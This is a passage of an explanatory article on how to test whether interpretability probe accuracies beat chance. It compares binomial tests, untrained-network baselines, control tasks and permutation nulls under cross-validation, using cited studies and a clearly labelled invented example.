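# Testing whether interpretability probe results beat chance: null models compared with binomial chance levels

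## What does it mean for a probe to beat chance?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that an input produces at a layer are its activations at that layer. A language model of modest size produces hundreds of activations for every word at every layer, and none of them comes with a label such as "plural noun" or "angry customer".

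A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, the sentiment of a film review or the truth of a statement. When a probe predicts well on new inputs, researchers commonly conclude that the network encodes the property. To support that conclusion, they compare the probe's score with the score it would get if the activations held no information about the property. They can calculate this baseline in more than one way, and the choice can change whether the same result counts as better than chance.

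### How a probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave these classifiers their name and likened them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They used linear probes, which multiply each activation by its own weight, then add the products and a constant. With two classes, a linear probe predicts one class when the total is above zero and the other when it is below. Training adjusts the probe's weights so that its predictions match the known labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed during this training, because changing them would change what the probe is meant to measure.

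The score has to come from examples outside that training set. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for instance, the researchers had 784 items and 2,048 activations for each. A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels at all, meaningless ones included, so its accuracy on the training items is worth nothing. (They compressed the activations to 16 numbers per item before fitting the probe.)

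Researchers usually use cross-validation to measure a probe's accuracy fairly on a small dataset. They split the data into parts, called folds, and test each fold with a probe trained on the others. With 1,000 sentences and ten equal folds, each probe trains on 900 sentences and predicts the labels of the remaining 100. Every sentence gets one prediction from a probe that never trained on it, and the share of correct predictions is the cross-validated accuracy.

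### Why 62% says little alone

In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which is impossible to tell from the number alone.

Trained and untrained networks can produce the same above-chance probe score. _What you can cram into a single $&!#* vector_ (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) tested whether probes could tell intact sentences from sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. The probes were small neural networks, somewhat more flexible than linear ones. Half the sentences were intact, so guessing gives 50%. Probes on two networks of different designs scored 62.0%. The first network had been trained to reproduce its input sentence. The same design with random weights scored 49.8%, so the whole gain over guessing came with training. The second network had random weights and no training,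 though it received ready-made word vectors as input. A basic classifier that looked only at which word pairs occurred in the text, without any network, scored 63.8%.

The same 62% score resulted from training in one case and was a by-product of the network's design in the other. Counting word pairs did slightly better in both cases.

A probe can also beat chance by learning the task itself, rather than by reading out what the network has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model, and it was right for 97.2% of words. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, with no linguistic content, and trained the probe to predict those tags. It reached 71.2%. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so the probe must have memorised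 them from its own training examples, using information in the activations that identified each word. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags, to 97.3%, and by 21.6 points on the random ones, to 92.8%.

### What "chance" may mean

The simplest chance level is the accuracy of uniform guessing, which is 50% for two classes and 10% for ten. A second is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. The two are equal when the classes are balanced, but the second is higher when they are not. If nine statements in ten are true, a probe that always answers "true" is right 90% of the time without using any information from the activations. Both are theoretical chance levels, which a researcher can compute without running anything.

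"Chance" can also mean the best guess from a trivial cue. In English the subject of a sentence usually comes early, so a rule that looks only at a word's position will identify many subjects. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed networks for 1,327 fine-grained grammatical tags. Guessing uniformly among the tags would be right less than once in a thousand tries, but giving each word its most common tag in the training data, regardless of context, was right 71.6% of the time. A probe with 65% accuracy on this task would therefore do far better than uniform guessing but worse than choosing each word's most common tag.

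*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) describes a similar case in a well-known result. Othello-GPT is a network trained to continue sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and earlier researchers had probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. The published linear probe had an accuracy of 0.74, well above the 0.46 that Garg gives as chance. But a classifier that used only which player had placed each disc, and ignored any later flips, reached 0.80. When later researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 0.99, compared with 0.81 for a classifier using the same simple cues. So the network did hold information about flips, but the 0.74 result gave no evidence of it.

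Researchers have no agreed list of cues to rule out. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* counts a probe as evidence about the inside of the model only if it beats both always guessing the most common class and a classifier trained on the text of the question. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions that leaked into a model's training data, requires comparisons with a random-label task and with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of items. It summarizes the literature as showing that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. That seems right, and declaring the control is important because readers need to know which chance level a probe has beaten to understand what the result shows.

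### Null hypotheses and p-values

A null hypothesis states that the effect being tested is absent. The null distribution is the spread of scores to expect if that statement is true. Even when there is nothing to find, a probe might score 51% on one set of sentences and 48% on another, and the null distribution shows how often each score would occur. A researcher can derive this distribution from a formula, as in the binomial test, which treats every prediction as an independent guess. Alternatively, they can build a null model, a version of the network or the data with the effect removed, and run the same analysis on it many times.

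The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. When it falls below a threshold fixed in advance, often 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and declares an effect. The false positive rate is how often the researcher would declare an effect when the stated null hypothesis is true. For a sound test with a threshold of 0.05, that rate is at most 5%.

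A p-value is computed by assuming that one particular null hypothesis is true, though it is easy to misread as the probability that there is no effect. It doesn't test any other null hypothesis. This matters for probes because "better than chance" can mean rejecting any of at least three null hypotheses.

### Three hypotheses under one phrase

The guessing null is the hypothesis that the probe's predictions are guesses, each with the same fixed chance of being right, regardless of the item or whether the other predictions were right. Comparing the probe's accuracy with 50% tests this hypothesis.

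Under the unrelated-labels null, the labels have nothing to do with the activations. This differs from the guessing null because the probe has still been trained, and training can still bias its predictions. *Probing with Noise* (2022) separates the two cases with two baselines: random predictions, and a probe trained on randomly generated vectors, which can learn only how common each class is. If 70% of the items belong to one class, the probe trained on random vectors will tend to predict that class and score near 70%. A test against 50% will then strongly reject the guessing null, even though the vectors contain no information about the labels. Balancing the classes fixes this problem, but it does not make the predictions independent of one another. In cross-validation, the same sentences help train most of the probes, so a score that would be rare among independent guesses may be less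 rare for a probe trained on uninformative activations.

Under the untrained-network null, a probe does no better on the trained network than on an untrained one of the same design. The labels may still be related to the activations, even strongly, but training hasn't made them easier to predict. Layers with random weights scramble their input without destroying it, so a probe can often still recover the labels. Sometimes the scrambling even helps. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a small image network for handwritten digits before any training, the probes' error rate fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. An error rate of 2% on ten digits is far better than guessing, so the labels were clearly related to the activations even though the network had learned nothing.

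*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's Stanford NLP blog post about his work with Liang, compares probing to training an image classifier on a camera's pictures. Being able to train the classifier does not show that the camera has learned to classify images.

A probe can therefore reject the unrelated-labels null without rejecting the untrained-network null, and this has happened in published results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model. It used 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation, and repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with freshly drawn random weights. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers were beginning to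 differ from them. Conneau and colleagues found almost no difference between trained and random networks in one case, though they did not test this formally. On a balanced task of detecting sentences with one word replaced, one of their network designs scored 73.3% with random weights and between 73.2% and 73.4% after training on translation.

The untrained-network null is a meaningful test, however, and trained networks often do much better. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) examined grammatical features of words in many languages. Its random models clearly beat the most-common-class baseline but fell far below the trained ones, and they seemed to get their accuracy mostly from word identity. Even in *The Dead Salmons*, BERT's middle layers outperformed the random copies when the task changed from sentiment to parts of speech.

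The claim determines which of the three hypotheses a researcher needs to reject. Someone who wants a working detector for angry customers, and does not care where the signal comes from, can stop after rejecting the unrelated-labels null. But saying that a network *has learned* to represent anger is a claim about training, so it also requires rejecting the untrained-network null. According to the Stanford post, probing tests whether a specified kind of probe, trained in a specified way on a specified dataset, can predict the property from the activations, whether the prediction carries over to unseen examples, and whether it is better than a prediction from a baseline representation. Much of the confusion over "above chance" comes from researchers who establish the first two conditions and write as if they had also established the third.

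### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers to give the different tests a common case. A researcher has 1,000 sentences in two balanced classes and trains a linear probe on one layer of a trained language model. She builds two null distributions. For the shuffled-label null, she repeatedly shuffles the probe's labels and reruns the whole probing procedure on the same activations. For the random-weight null, she keeps the true labels and probes many networks with the same architecture but random weights.

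| Quantity (all values invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validated accuracy, trained network | 0.620 |
| Theoretical chance level, two balanced classes | 0.500 |
| Shuffled-label null: mean | 0.500 |
| Shuffled-label null: standard deviation | 0.020 |
| Random-weight null: mean | 0.600 |
| Random-weight null: standard deviation | 0.012 |

The standard deviation measures how far a typical null score lies from the null mean. The sample size and the ten folds match those in the BERT sentiment experiment in *The Dead Salmons*, but the accuracies and spreads do not come from any experiment.

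## How does the binomial test decide, and when is its error rate wrong?

The binomial test computes a p-value for the guessing null, under which each prediction is right with the same probability p, independently of the rest. Any particular sequence of n guesses with i right answers then has probability pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and a binomial coefficient counts how many such sequences exist. The p-value for a probe with k right answers is the total probability of getting k or more:

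$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i}\,(1-p)^{n-i}$$

With c equally common classes, the probability p of guessing an item correctly is 1/c. Ten guesses between two classes have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, of which 45 have eight right answers, 10 have nine and 1 has ten. A guesser therefore gets eight or more right with probability 56/1,024, or about 0.055, so a probe with 80% accuracy on ten items just misses the 0.05 threshold. The probability of nine or more right is 11/1,024, or about 0.011, which is well below the threshold.

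For larger samples, a normal distribution can approximate the binomial sum. The number of right guesses has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so accuracy has mean p and standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). Statisticians usually accept the approximation when np(1 − p) is above 5. For 1,000 items in two balanced classes, this value is 250.

In the invented example, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158. The probe's accuracy of 0.620 is 0.120 above chance, or about 7.6 standard errors. Guessing would reach an accuracy that high less than once in ten trillion tries, so the test rejects the guessing null at any threshold a researcher might pick.

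### Why 60% can be noise

Much of the evidence on how this test behaves comes from neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on brain recordings much as others train probes on activations. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, warned against comparing the accuracy of such classifiers with the theoretical chance level of 50%. They generated 100 data sets of pure noise, assigned arbitrary labels and ran ten-fold cross-validation. With fewer than 100 samples, some two-class accuracies reached 70%. Changing the type of classifier, changing the number of folds or repeating the cross-validation 20 times did not solve the problem.

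They also used the binomial formula to tabulate how high an accuracy has to be. These are some of their thresholds for two classes:

| Test items | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| 200 | 56.0% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 57.0% |

A probe has to exceed these figures, not just match them. The software function behind the table finds the smallest count of right answers that guessing exceeds at most 5% of the time (or 1%, or 0.1%). For 200 items and the 0.05 level, that count is 112, or 56%. Guessing gets 113 or more right with a probability of about 0.04, but 112 or more with a probability of about 0.052, which is slightly too high. With 20 items, each extra right answer adds five percentage points, so the difference between matching and exceeding the threshold can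 decide the result.

### What the test assumes

The binomial test is exact when a researcher trains a probe, fixes it, and scores it once on new items whose labels are independent fair coin tosses, unrelated to the activations. Each prediction then matches its label with probability one half, independently of the rest, even if the probe is badly trained or answers "true" to everything. The score then depends only on luck in the draw of test items, which the binomial formula fully accounts for.

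Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014) confirmed this by simulation in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*. When they trained a classifier on one random dataset and scored it on a second, independent one, the accuracies followed the binomial distribution.

The argument fails under any of three conditions, all of which occur in probing experiments: the coins are biased, several items share one toss, or the probe was influenced by the tosses used to score it.

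### Unequal classes

A probe that always predicts the most common class can beat 50% accuracy without using the activations, and the binomial test makes this look like strong evidence. With 1,000 test items, 70% of them in one class, such a probe scores more than 12 standard errors above 50%. *Diagnostic biases in translational bioinformatics* reports a real case from medical data, in which a classifier averaged 72.7% accuracy over 100 random splits into training and test sets by identifying every member of one class and none of the other.

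One repair is to keep the binomial formula but set p to the share of the most common class. Another is to score the probe by balanced accuracy, which *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues, 2016) describes as the average of the accuracies within each class. A probe that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one class and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

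Balanced accuracy needs its own standard error. With 900 items in one class and 100 in the other, a guesser's accuracy on the small class has a standard error of 0.05, and that accuracy makes up half the score. The standard error of balanced accuracy is therefore 0.026. A researcher who puts balanced accuracy into the ordinary binomial formula with n = 1,000 will use 0.0158 instead and get too many false positives.

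### Several items from one sentence

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a probe can make a prediction for every token. A hundred sentences of ten tokens each give 1,000 predictions, but these may not be independent. If the label describes the whole sentence, such as its sentiment, the ten predictions for that sentence act like a single coin toss, because the probe will tend to get them all right or all wrong.

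If each group has m items and the correctness of any two items in it has correlation r, the standard error is √(1 + (m − 1)r) times what the binomial test assumes. With ten tokens per sentence and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1.67. The 1,000 tokens then carry about as much information as 357 independent items, and a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 16%. If the tokens in a sentence are always all correct or all wrong, the factor is 3.16 and the rate is about 30%. In that case, the standard error in the invented example would be 0.05, and an accuracy of 0.62 would be only 2.4 standard errors above chance.

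Counting whole sentences instead of tokens is a reasonable first step, but the binomial test's error rate can still be wrong under cross-validation. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* simulated brain scans with 15 blocks of measurements per condition and no difference between the conditions. When each block counted as one guess, the test was too strict. It never rejected the null hypothesis in 1,000 data sets, although a threshold of 0.05 allows about 50 rejections. When the researchers tested each block ten times, each time paired with a different block, and counted every repeat as a guess, the test greatly overstated significance.

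Groups can also raise the accuracy itself. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, studied classes made up of smaller clusters, such as several measurements from each person. According to BCCN Munich's summary, a classifier can exploit the clusters to score above chance even when both classes come from the same distribution. The excess depends on the number of clusters and how similar the members of each cluster are, and it grows as the clusters differ more from one another. A wider standard error will not correct this, because the whole null distribution has moved upwards. The null has to reproduce the grouping, which permuting the labels of whole clusters can do.

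### Overlapping training folds

Cross-validation makes predictions dependent on one another even when the items are independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two of the ten probes share eight of their nine training folds, and each item's label is used to train the nine probes that don't predict that item. An unusual batch of labels in one fold can therefore affect predictions in all the others.

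Write σ² for the variance of a single prediction's correctness, ω for the covariance of two predictions in the same fold and γ for the covariance of two predictions in different folds. With n items in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validated accuracy is:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

The binomial test keeps only the first term. The other two can matter even when ω and γ are tiny, because each pair of predictions contributes to them, and 1,000 predictions make almost half a million pairs. In the invented example, the shuffled-label null has a standard deviation of 0.020, while the binomial formula gives 0.0158. If γ accounts for all of the difference, the correlation between predictions in different folds is only about 0.0007.

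Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimate of this variance from the cross-validation run itself, such as one used to correct the test, can be unbiased for every possible distribution of data. A single run doesn't provide enough information to separate the covariances from the unknown true accuracy. Two predictions in different folds may both be right because their errors are correlated or because the probe is good, and averaging over more pairs doesn't distinguish these explanations. In the earlier conference version of the paper, Bengio and Grandvalet added that naive estimators "may grossly underestimate variance". One such estimator is used when a t-test treats the ten fold accuracies as independent measurements.

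Combrisson and Jerbi cite a 1995 proof by Ron Kohavi that cross-validated accuracy follows the binomial distribution if the classifier is stable, meaning that its predictions stay the same when any one fold is left out of training. A probe that has found a strong signal may be nearly stable. But the p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no signal to find. In that case, the probe fits chance patterns in its training data, so removing a fold can change many of its predictions.

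### Measured error rates under cross-validation

Noirhomme and colleagues generated 10,000 sets of random features with random labels for each setting, classified them with linear discriminant analysis (a method that draws a straight boundary between two classes), and counted how often each test declared an effect at the 0.05 level. Since there was never an effect, a valid test should declare one at most 5% of the time.

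| Cross-validation scheme | Binomial test, 100 items | 50 items | 30 items | Permutation test, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one item out | 8% | 10% | 9% | 4% |
| Ten folds, repeated 10 times | 7% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Five folds, repeated 10 times | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Two folds, repeated 10 times | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The binomial test is too lenient in the upper rows and too strict in the bottom one. Overlap between training sets widens the null distribution, and averaging over repeated splits narrows it again. The two effects happen to cancel for five folds repeated ten times. Without the repeats, the null distribution was wider than the binomial for all four schemes, and it was widest for leave-one-out. At the 0.01 level, leave-one-out gave 3% false positives instead of the nominal 1%.

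The binomial test's false positive rate also changed with the number of features. With a support vector machine (another linear classifier), 100 items and one item left out at a time, the rate was 13% with 40 features, 8% with 400 and 2% with 10,000. Probe studies vary at least as much in the number of activations they use, so a researcher can't tell in advance whether the test will give too many false positives or too few.

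The choice of test also changed conclusions about real patients. In an earlier experiment, 16 people with severe brain damage tried to answer questions through a brain–computer interface. There were four possible responses, so chance accuracy was 25%. The binomial test found above-chance accuracy in three patients, at 50%, 50% and 57%. When Noirhomme and colleagues reanalysed the data with a permutation test, the p-values were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03, so only one patient's result remained significant. The reverse happened in a brain-scan study of 29 people with and without Parkinson's disease. One combination of tasks separated the groups with 62% accuracy, which was below the binomial threshold of 66% but significant by the permutation test.

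The two papers are compatible, although Combrisson and Jerbi's results look more reassuring. On their noise data, the binomial and permutation thresholds were "reasonably close", with the permutation thresholds slightly higher for small samples, and the difference soon vanished as the samples grew. The standard error shrinks as n grows, so even a null distribution that stays 20% too wide produces a smaller and smaller gap in percentage points. With 500 items, it would move the 0.05 threshold only from about 53.7% to 54.4%. That difference is hard to see on a graph, but the binomial threshold would still give a false positive rate of about 8.5%. Combrisson and Jerbi note that the deviations can matter below about 100 items, and they suggest checking the binomial threshold against a permutation test on at least part of the data.

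Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) recommend a binomial test when there is no cross-validation and a permutation test when there is. The choice hardly matters for a probe that scores far above chance. In the invented example, an accuracy of 0.620 is still six standard deviations above chance when the standard deviation is the wider 0.020. The choice does matter for small effects. For example, an accuracy of 0.53 on the same 1,000 sentences has a p-value of 0.029 under the binomial formula and 0.067 with the wider standard deviation.

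### Tuning on the test data

Researchers choose many settings of a probe, such as how strongly to penalise large weights or which activations to keep. If they try several and report the best cross-validated accuracy, they have used the test items to help choose the probe. Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix explain that this biases the reported figure, because choosing the smallest of several estimated errors partly selects for luck. If ten settings gave independent results on uninformative activations, at least one would pass the 0.05 threshold 40% of the time. Real settings give correlated results, so the true rate is lower, but still above 5%.

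The selection can also happen before cross-validation. If a researcher uses all the labels to pick the 50 most predictive activations, and only then splits the data into folds, the labels of the test items have already influenced which activations the probe uses.

In *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, Mari, Henderson and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell from brain recordings whether a person was looking at a face or a scene, and chose its features and settings by cross-validated accuracy. Its accuracy was 75% on the 40 people used for development, 69% when 25 of them came back for a second session, and 64% on 51 new people. Some of the drop must come from differences between people and between sessions, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. Still, a binomial test on the 75% would not have accounted for the search over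 features and settings that produced it.

The usual solution is nested cross-validation, which Kassraian-Fard and colleagues recommend. An inner round of cross-validation selects the settings using only the training folds, and the outer test fold is used once, for scoring.

### Related items on both sides of the split

Some data sets contain paraphrases, or the same sentence template filled with different names. If one version is in the training set and another with the same label is in the test set, the probe can recognise the template and recall its label. Hewitt and Liang's probe similarly memorised random word tags. The binomial test would strongly reject the null hypothesis that the probe was guessing, and this would be correct, because the probe was recalling its training examples. But the result would not show that the probe could predict the property for new sentences or words.

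Keeping related items in the same fold prevents this. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age, using sentences made by filling 340 contexts with contrasting pairs such as "man" and "woman". They kept all the sentences from each context in one fold, including both members of every pair.

### Calibrating the test on noise

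Hai and Li also checked their test's false positive rate, which few probing papers report. Instead of accuracy, they used AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen item of one class a higher score than a randomly chosen item of the other. Chance is 0.5, as for balanced accuracy, but AUC doesn't require a cutoff between the classes.

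For a fixed probe scored on new items, the null variance of AUC has an exact formula. If labels and scores are unrelated, every way of distributing the labels over the ranked scores is equally likely, so the variance depends only on the number of items in each class, n₊ and n₋, provided there are no ties:

$$\sigma_0^2 = \frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}$$

With 150 items in each class, σ₀ is 0.033, and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires an AUC above 0.555.

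Their actual procedure was more complicated. They ran five-fold cross-validation, pooled the predictions from all folds into one AUC, repeated this with five random splits of the data and averaged the results. Pooling may itself introduce error. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that it biases AUC in many forms of cross-validation because the scores come from different classifiers. Hai and Li tested how the whole procedure behaved without any signal by replacing the activations with random numbers and rerunning everything else unchanged, 1,000 times for most settings and 400 times for the largest.

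The average AUC stayed within 0.007 of 0.5, so bias was small. The spread was the main problem. It was between 1.17 and 1.31 times σ₀ in the eleven valid settings, and it did not shrink towards σ₀ as the number of items rose from 100 to 1,000. In a twelfth setting, they deliberately drew 1,000 items from a pool of only 680, so that some items appeared more than once, and the spread rose to 1.92 times σ₀. The false positive rate at a nominal 5% depended on which null standard deviation they assumed:

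| Assumed null standard deviation | False positive rate, eleven valid settings | With repeated items |
|---|---|---|
| σ₀/√5 | 22–32% | 37% |
| σ₀ | 7–11% | 22% |
| 1.4σ₀ | 2–4% | 12% |

An earlier version of their analysis used σ₀/√5, which treats the five ways of splitting as independent experiments. All five reused the same items, so averaging them removed much less noise than dividing by √5 implies. With σ₀ itself, the error rates are about what the wider spread predicts. If the true standard deviation is 1.3 times the assumed one, a cutoff at 1.645 assumed standard deviations equals 1.27 true standard deviations, which noise exceeds about 10% of the time.

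Hai and Li chose a factor of 1.4 to cover the largest inflation in the valid settings with some margin. With 150 items per class, this raises the required AUC from 0.555 to 0.577, which has the same effect as roughly halving the number of items. When they applied the wider scale to their main set of 216 results, 14 of the earlier detections disappeared and 162 remained. All 14 came from data in which at most a tenth of the sentences mentioned the demographic group, so they were already weak results.

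The factor of 1.4 is specific to their pipeline. Noirhomme's two-fold scheme would need a factor below 1, and even 1.4 was not enough once items were repeated. The method is easier to reuse than the number, since a researcher can run random features through the full procedure and count the false positives. Passing this check doesn't show that the test is calibrated for real activations, which have structure that random numbers lack, but a test that fails on noise needs fixing before anyone uses it on a network.

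### Accuracy below chance

Probes sometimes score well under the 50% expected by chance. One cause is that holding out a statement for testing changes the balance of labels in the training data. Suppose there are ten true and ten false statements, the activations contain no information about the labels, and the probe always predicts the more common label in its training data. When a true statement is left out, the remaining 19 contain nine true and ten false ones, so the probe wrongly predicts "false". When a false statement is left out, it wrongly predicts "true", so its cross-validated accuracy is 0%.

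*Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) traces a subtler form of this effect to class averages. Suppose an activation averages zero in both classes over the full data set. If the class A items in one test fold happen to average +0.09, those in the other nine folds must average −0.01 to bring the total back to zero. A probe trained on those nine folds therefore learns that class A has slightly lower values, when in the test fold it has higher ones. The same thing happens in each fold, so the effect does not average out.

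*Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (2016) reports that with small samples and weak effects, cross-validated accuracies have an asymmetric distribution that can extend considerably below chance. The binomial distribution for two balanced classes is symmetric around 50%, so it has the wrong shape here as well as the wrong width. A blogger discussing the paper in a post of the same name agreed that researchers should report permutation null distributions alongside accuracy, but found some of the paper's null distributions very oddly shaped. The size of the effect in ordinary data is therefore less certain than its existence.

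Related items with opposite labels can lower accuracy much further. For example, a data set might pair each statement with its negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and the probe might be trained on a language model whose weights have been scrambled. Scrambling destroys any information about geography in the weights, but two sentences with nearly the same words still produce nearly the same activations. If a random split puts one sentence in the training set and its partner in the test set, a probe that has memorised the first will tend to give the second the same label, which is wrong because the two have opposite labels. Training and test items are dependent in the same way as with paraphrases, but here the dependence lowers the score.

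A probe with 40% accuracy on 1,000 balanced items is more than six standard errors below chance, so independent guessing can't explain it. The result looks like an ordinary failure in a one-sided binomial test, where the p-value is near 1, but like a strong effect in a two-sided test. Reversing the probe's answers would give 60% accuracy, but that would come from how the researcher split the pairs, not from anything the model represents about truth. The sensible response is to inspect the split, keep each pair in one fold and balance the classes within folds. Hai and Li kept each pair together, and no AUC fell below chance by more than ordinary noise.

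## What does a null built from shuffled labels account for?

Hai and Li measured their test's error rate by replacing the activations with random numbers. A permutation test keeps the real activations, with all their structure, and shuffles the labels so that they no longer match the items. This accounts for unequal classes, large numbers of activations, overlapping folds and tuning, because all of these are also present in every shuffled run. It can't show why the true labels are related to the activations.

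### The procedure

1. Run the complete probing procedure with the true labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the items, leaving each item's activations in place.
3. Redo every step that uses the labels, such as dividing the items into class-balanced folds, selecting activations, tuning the penalty on large weights and fitting the probe.
4. Score the new probe against the shuffled labels, with the same measure as in step 1.
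5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, with a fresh shuffle each time. The scores form the null distribution.
6. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the true one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

Ojala and Garriga studied this permutation test for classifiers in 2010. Its null hypothesis is that the data and the labels are independent (Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López, 2017, *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*). For a probe, this is the unrelated-labels null.

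Arias and colleagues ran the test on 2,331 combinations of a data set and a classifier, and compared the p-values with the F-score, a standard performance measure that runs from 0 to 1. In 950 cases the F-score was between 0.5 and 0.9. The p-value was at most 0.045 in 459 of these cases and above 0.2 in 471, so a score in this range was almost no guide to whether the classifier had found a real relationship. One of their eight classifiers always predicts the most common class, and on balanced data it can get an F-score of 0.67 without using the data.

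### Why the test is valid

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, every order of the labels across the items is equally likely, so the true labels' score comes from the same distribution as the shuffled scores. With 19 shuffles there are 20 scores, and the true labels have at most a 1 in 20 chance of producing the single highest one. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis only when that happens has a false positive rate of at most 5%.

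This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the true labels with shuffled ones wouldn't change the joint distribution of the scores. The argument doesn't depend on how the probe works or on the shape of the null distribution, which is why the permutation test stayed close to its nominal error rate in all of Noirhomme's simulations.

The test requires the researcher to treat the true and shuffled labels in the same way. Suppose she uses the true labels to pick the 50 most predictive activations, then keeps those 50 when she shuffles the labels. Only the true score benefits from this selection, so the p-value is too small. If she instead repeats the selection with each set of shuffled labels, every score gets the same benefit. The null distribution might then centre on 70% instead of 50%, and the true score would be compared with that distribution. The p-value would be valid,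 but the accuracy would still be too high.

Shuffling also accounts for unequal classes, because it never changes how many items each class has. A probe that always gives the most common answer scores the same on every shuffle as on the true labels, so its p-value is 1.

### What to shuffle

Researchers use the word "shuffled" for three different procedures.

| What the researcher shuffles | What stays the same | What the shuffle breaks |
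|---|---|---|
| Only the test labels; the probe is frozen | Network, activations, probe and its predictions | Link between predictions and test labels |
| All the probe's labels; she refits the probe each time | Network, activations, whole probing procedure | Link between activations and labels, in training and testing |
| The labels that the network itself learns from; she retrains the network, then probes it with true labels | Architecture, training method, inputs, probe's labels | Link between the inputs and the network's own task |

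Freezing the probe takes by far the least computation, and it gives nearly the same answer as the binomial test. Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) used this method on brain recordings in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*. A volunteer silently repeated digits from zero to nine while sensors measured the magnetic fields around his head. A small neural network trained on 10,000 trials identified the digit in 22.6% of 1,000 test trials, compared with 10% for guessing. Kwon and colleagues kept those predictions fixed and shuffled the test labels 100,000 times. No shuffle reached 22.6%, and the lowest accuracy with a p-value below 0.01 was 12.3%.

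The exact binomial formula puts that threshold at 12.4%, which is one more right answer in 1,000. The methods nearly agree because each digit appeared in a tenth of the test trials, so after a shuffle every prediction has a one-in-ten chance of being right, just as a guess does. The spread can differ slightly because the null distribution generally gets narrower as a classifier's answers become more uneven. A classifier that answered "three" every time, for example, would score exactly 10% after every shuffle. Here a tiny difference was enough to move the threshold, because guessing reaches 12.3% with a probability of 0.0104.

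Freezing the classifier was valid here because the test trials came from a separate recording run, so their labels played no part in training, and because the digits appeared in pseudorandom order, which makes the labels within the run exchangeable by design.

With cross-validation, each label helps train the probes for the other folds, and shuffling the labels after training leaves that dependence out of the null distribution. *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (Henderson and Fulcher, 2022) describes software that offers null models with and without retraining, for classifiers trained on summary statistics of time series. Its "NullModelFits" option refits the classifier on shuffled labels with the same cross-validation. Its "ModelFreeShuffles" option compares shuffled copies of the labels with the original labels without using a classifier, which amounts to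 guessing with the right share of each class.

Henderson and Fulcher call the faster option a good approximation to refitting when cross-validation keeps the test data unseen. Noirhomme's simulations cast doubt on this for small data sets, because overlapping training folds widened the null distribution even though no probe was trained on its own test items. The difference could matter in the package's demonstration, which classified 28 brain recordings, 14 from each class, using six sets of statistics. With the faster option, one set scored 74%, with a p-value of 0.02 after correcting for testing six sets. Shuffling 28 balanced labels gives a null standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points. If refitting widened it by the same factor as in the invented example, where the standard deviation grows from 0.0158 to 0.020, the corrected p-value would be about 0.10.

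### Refitting the probe: a full example

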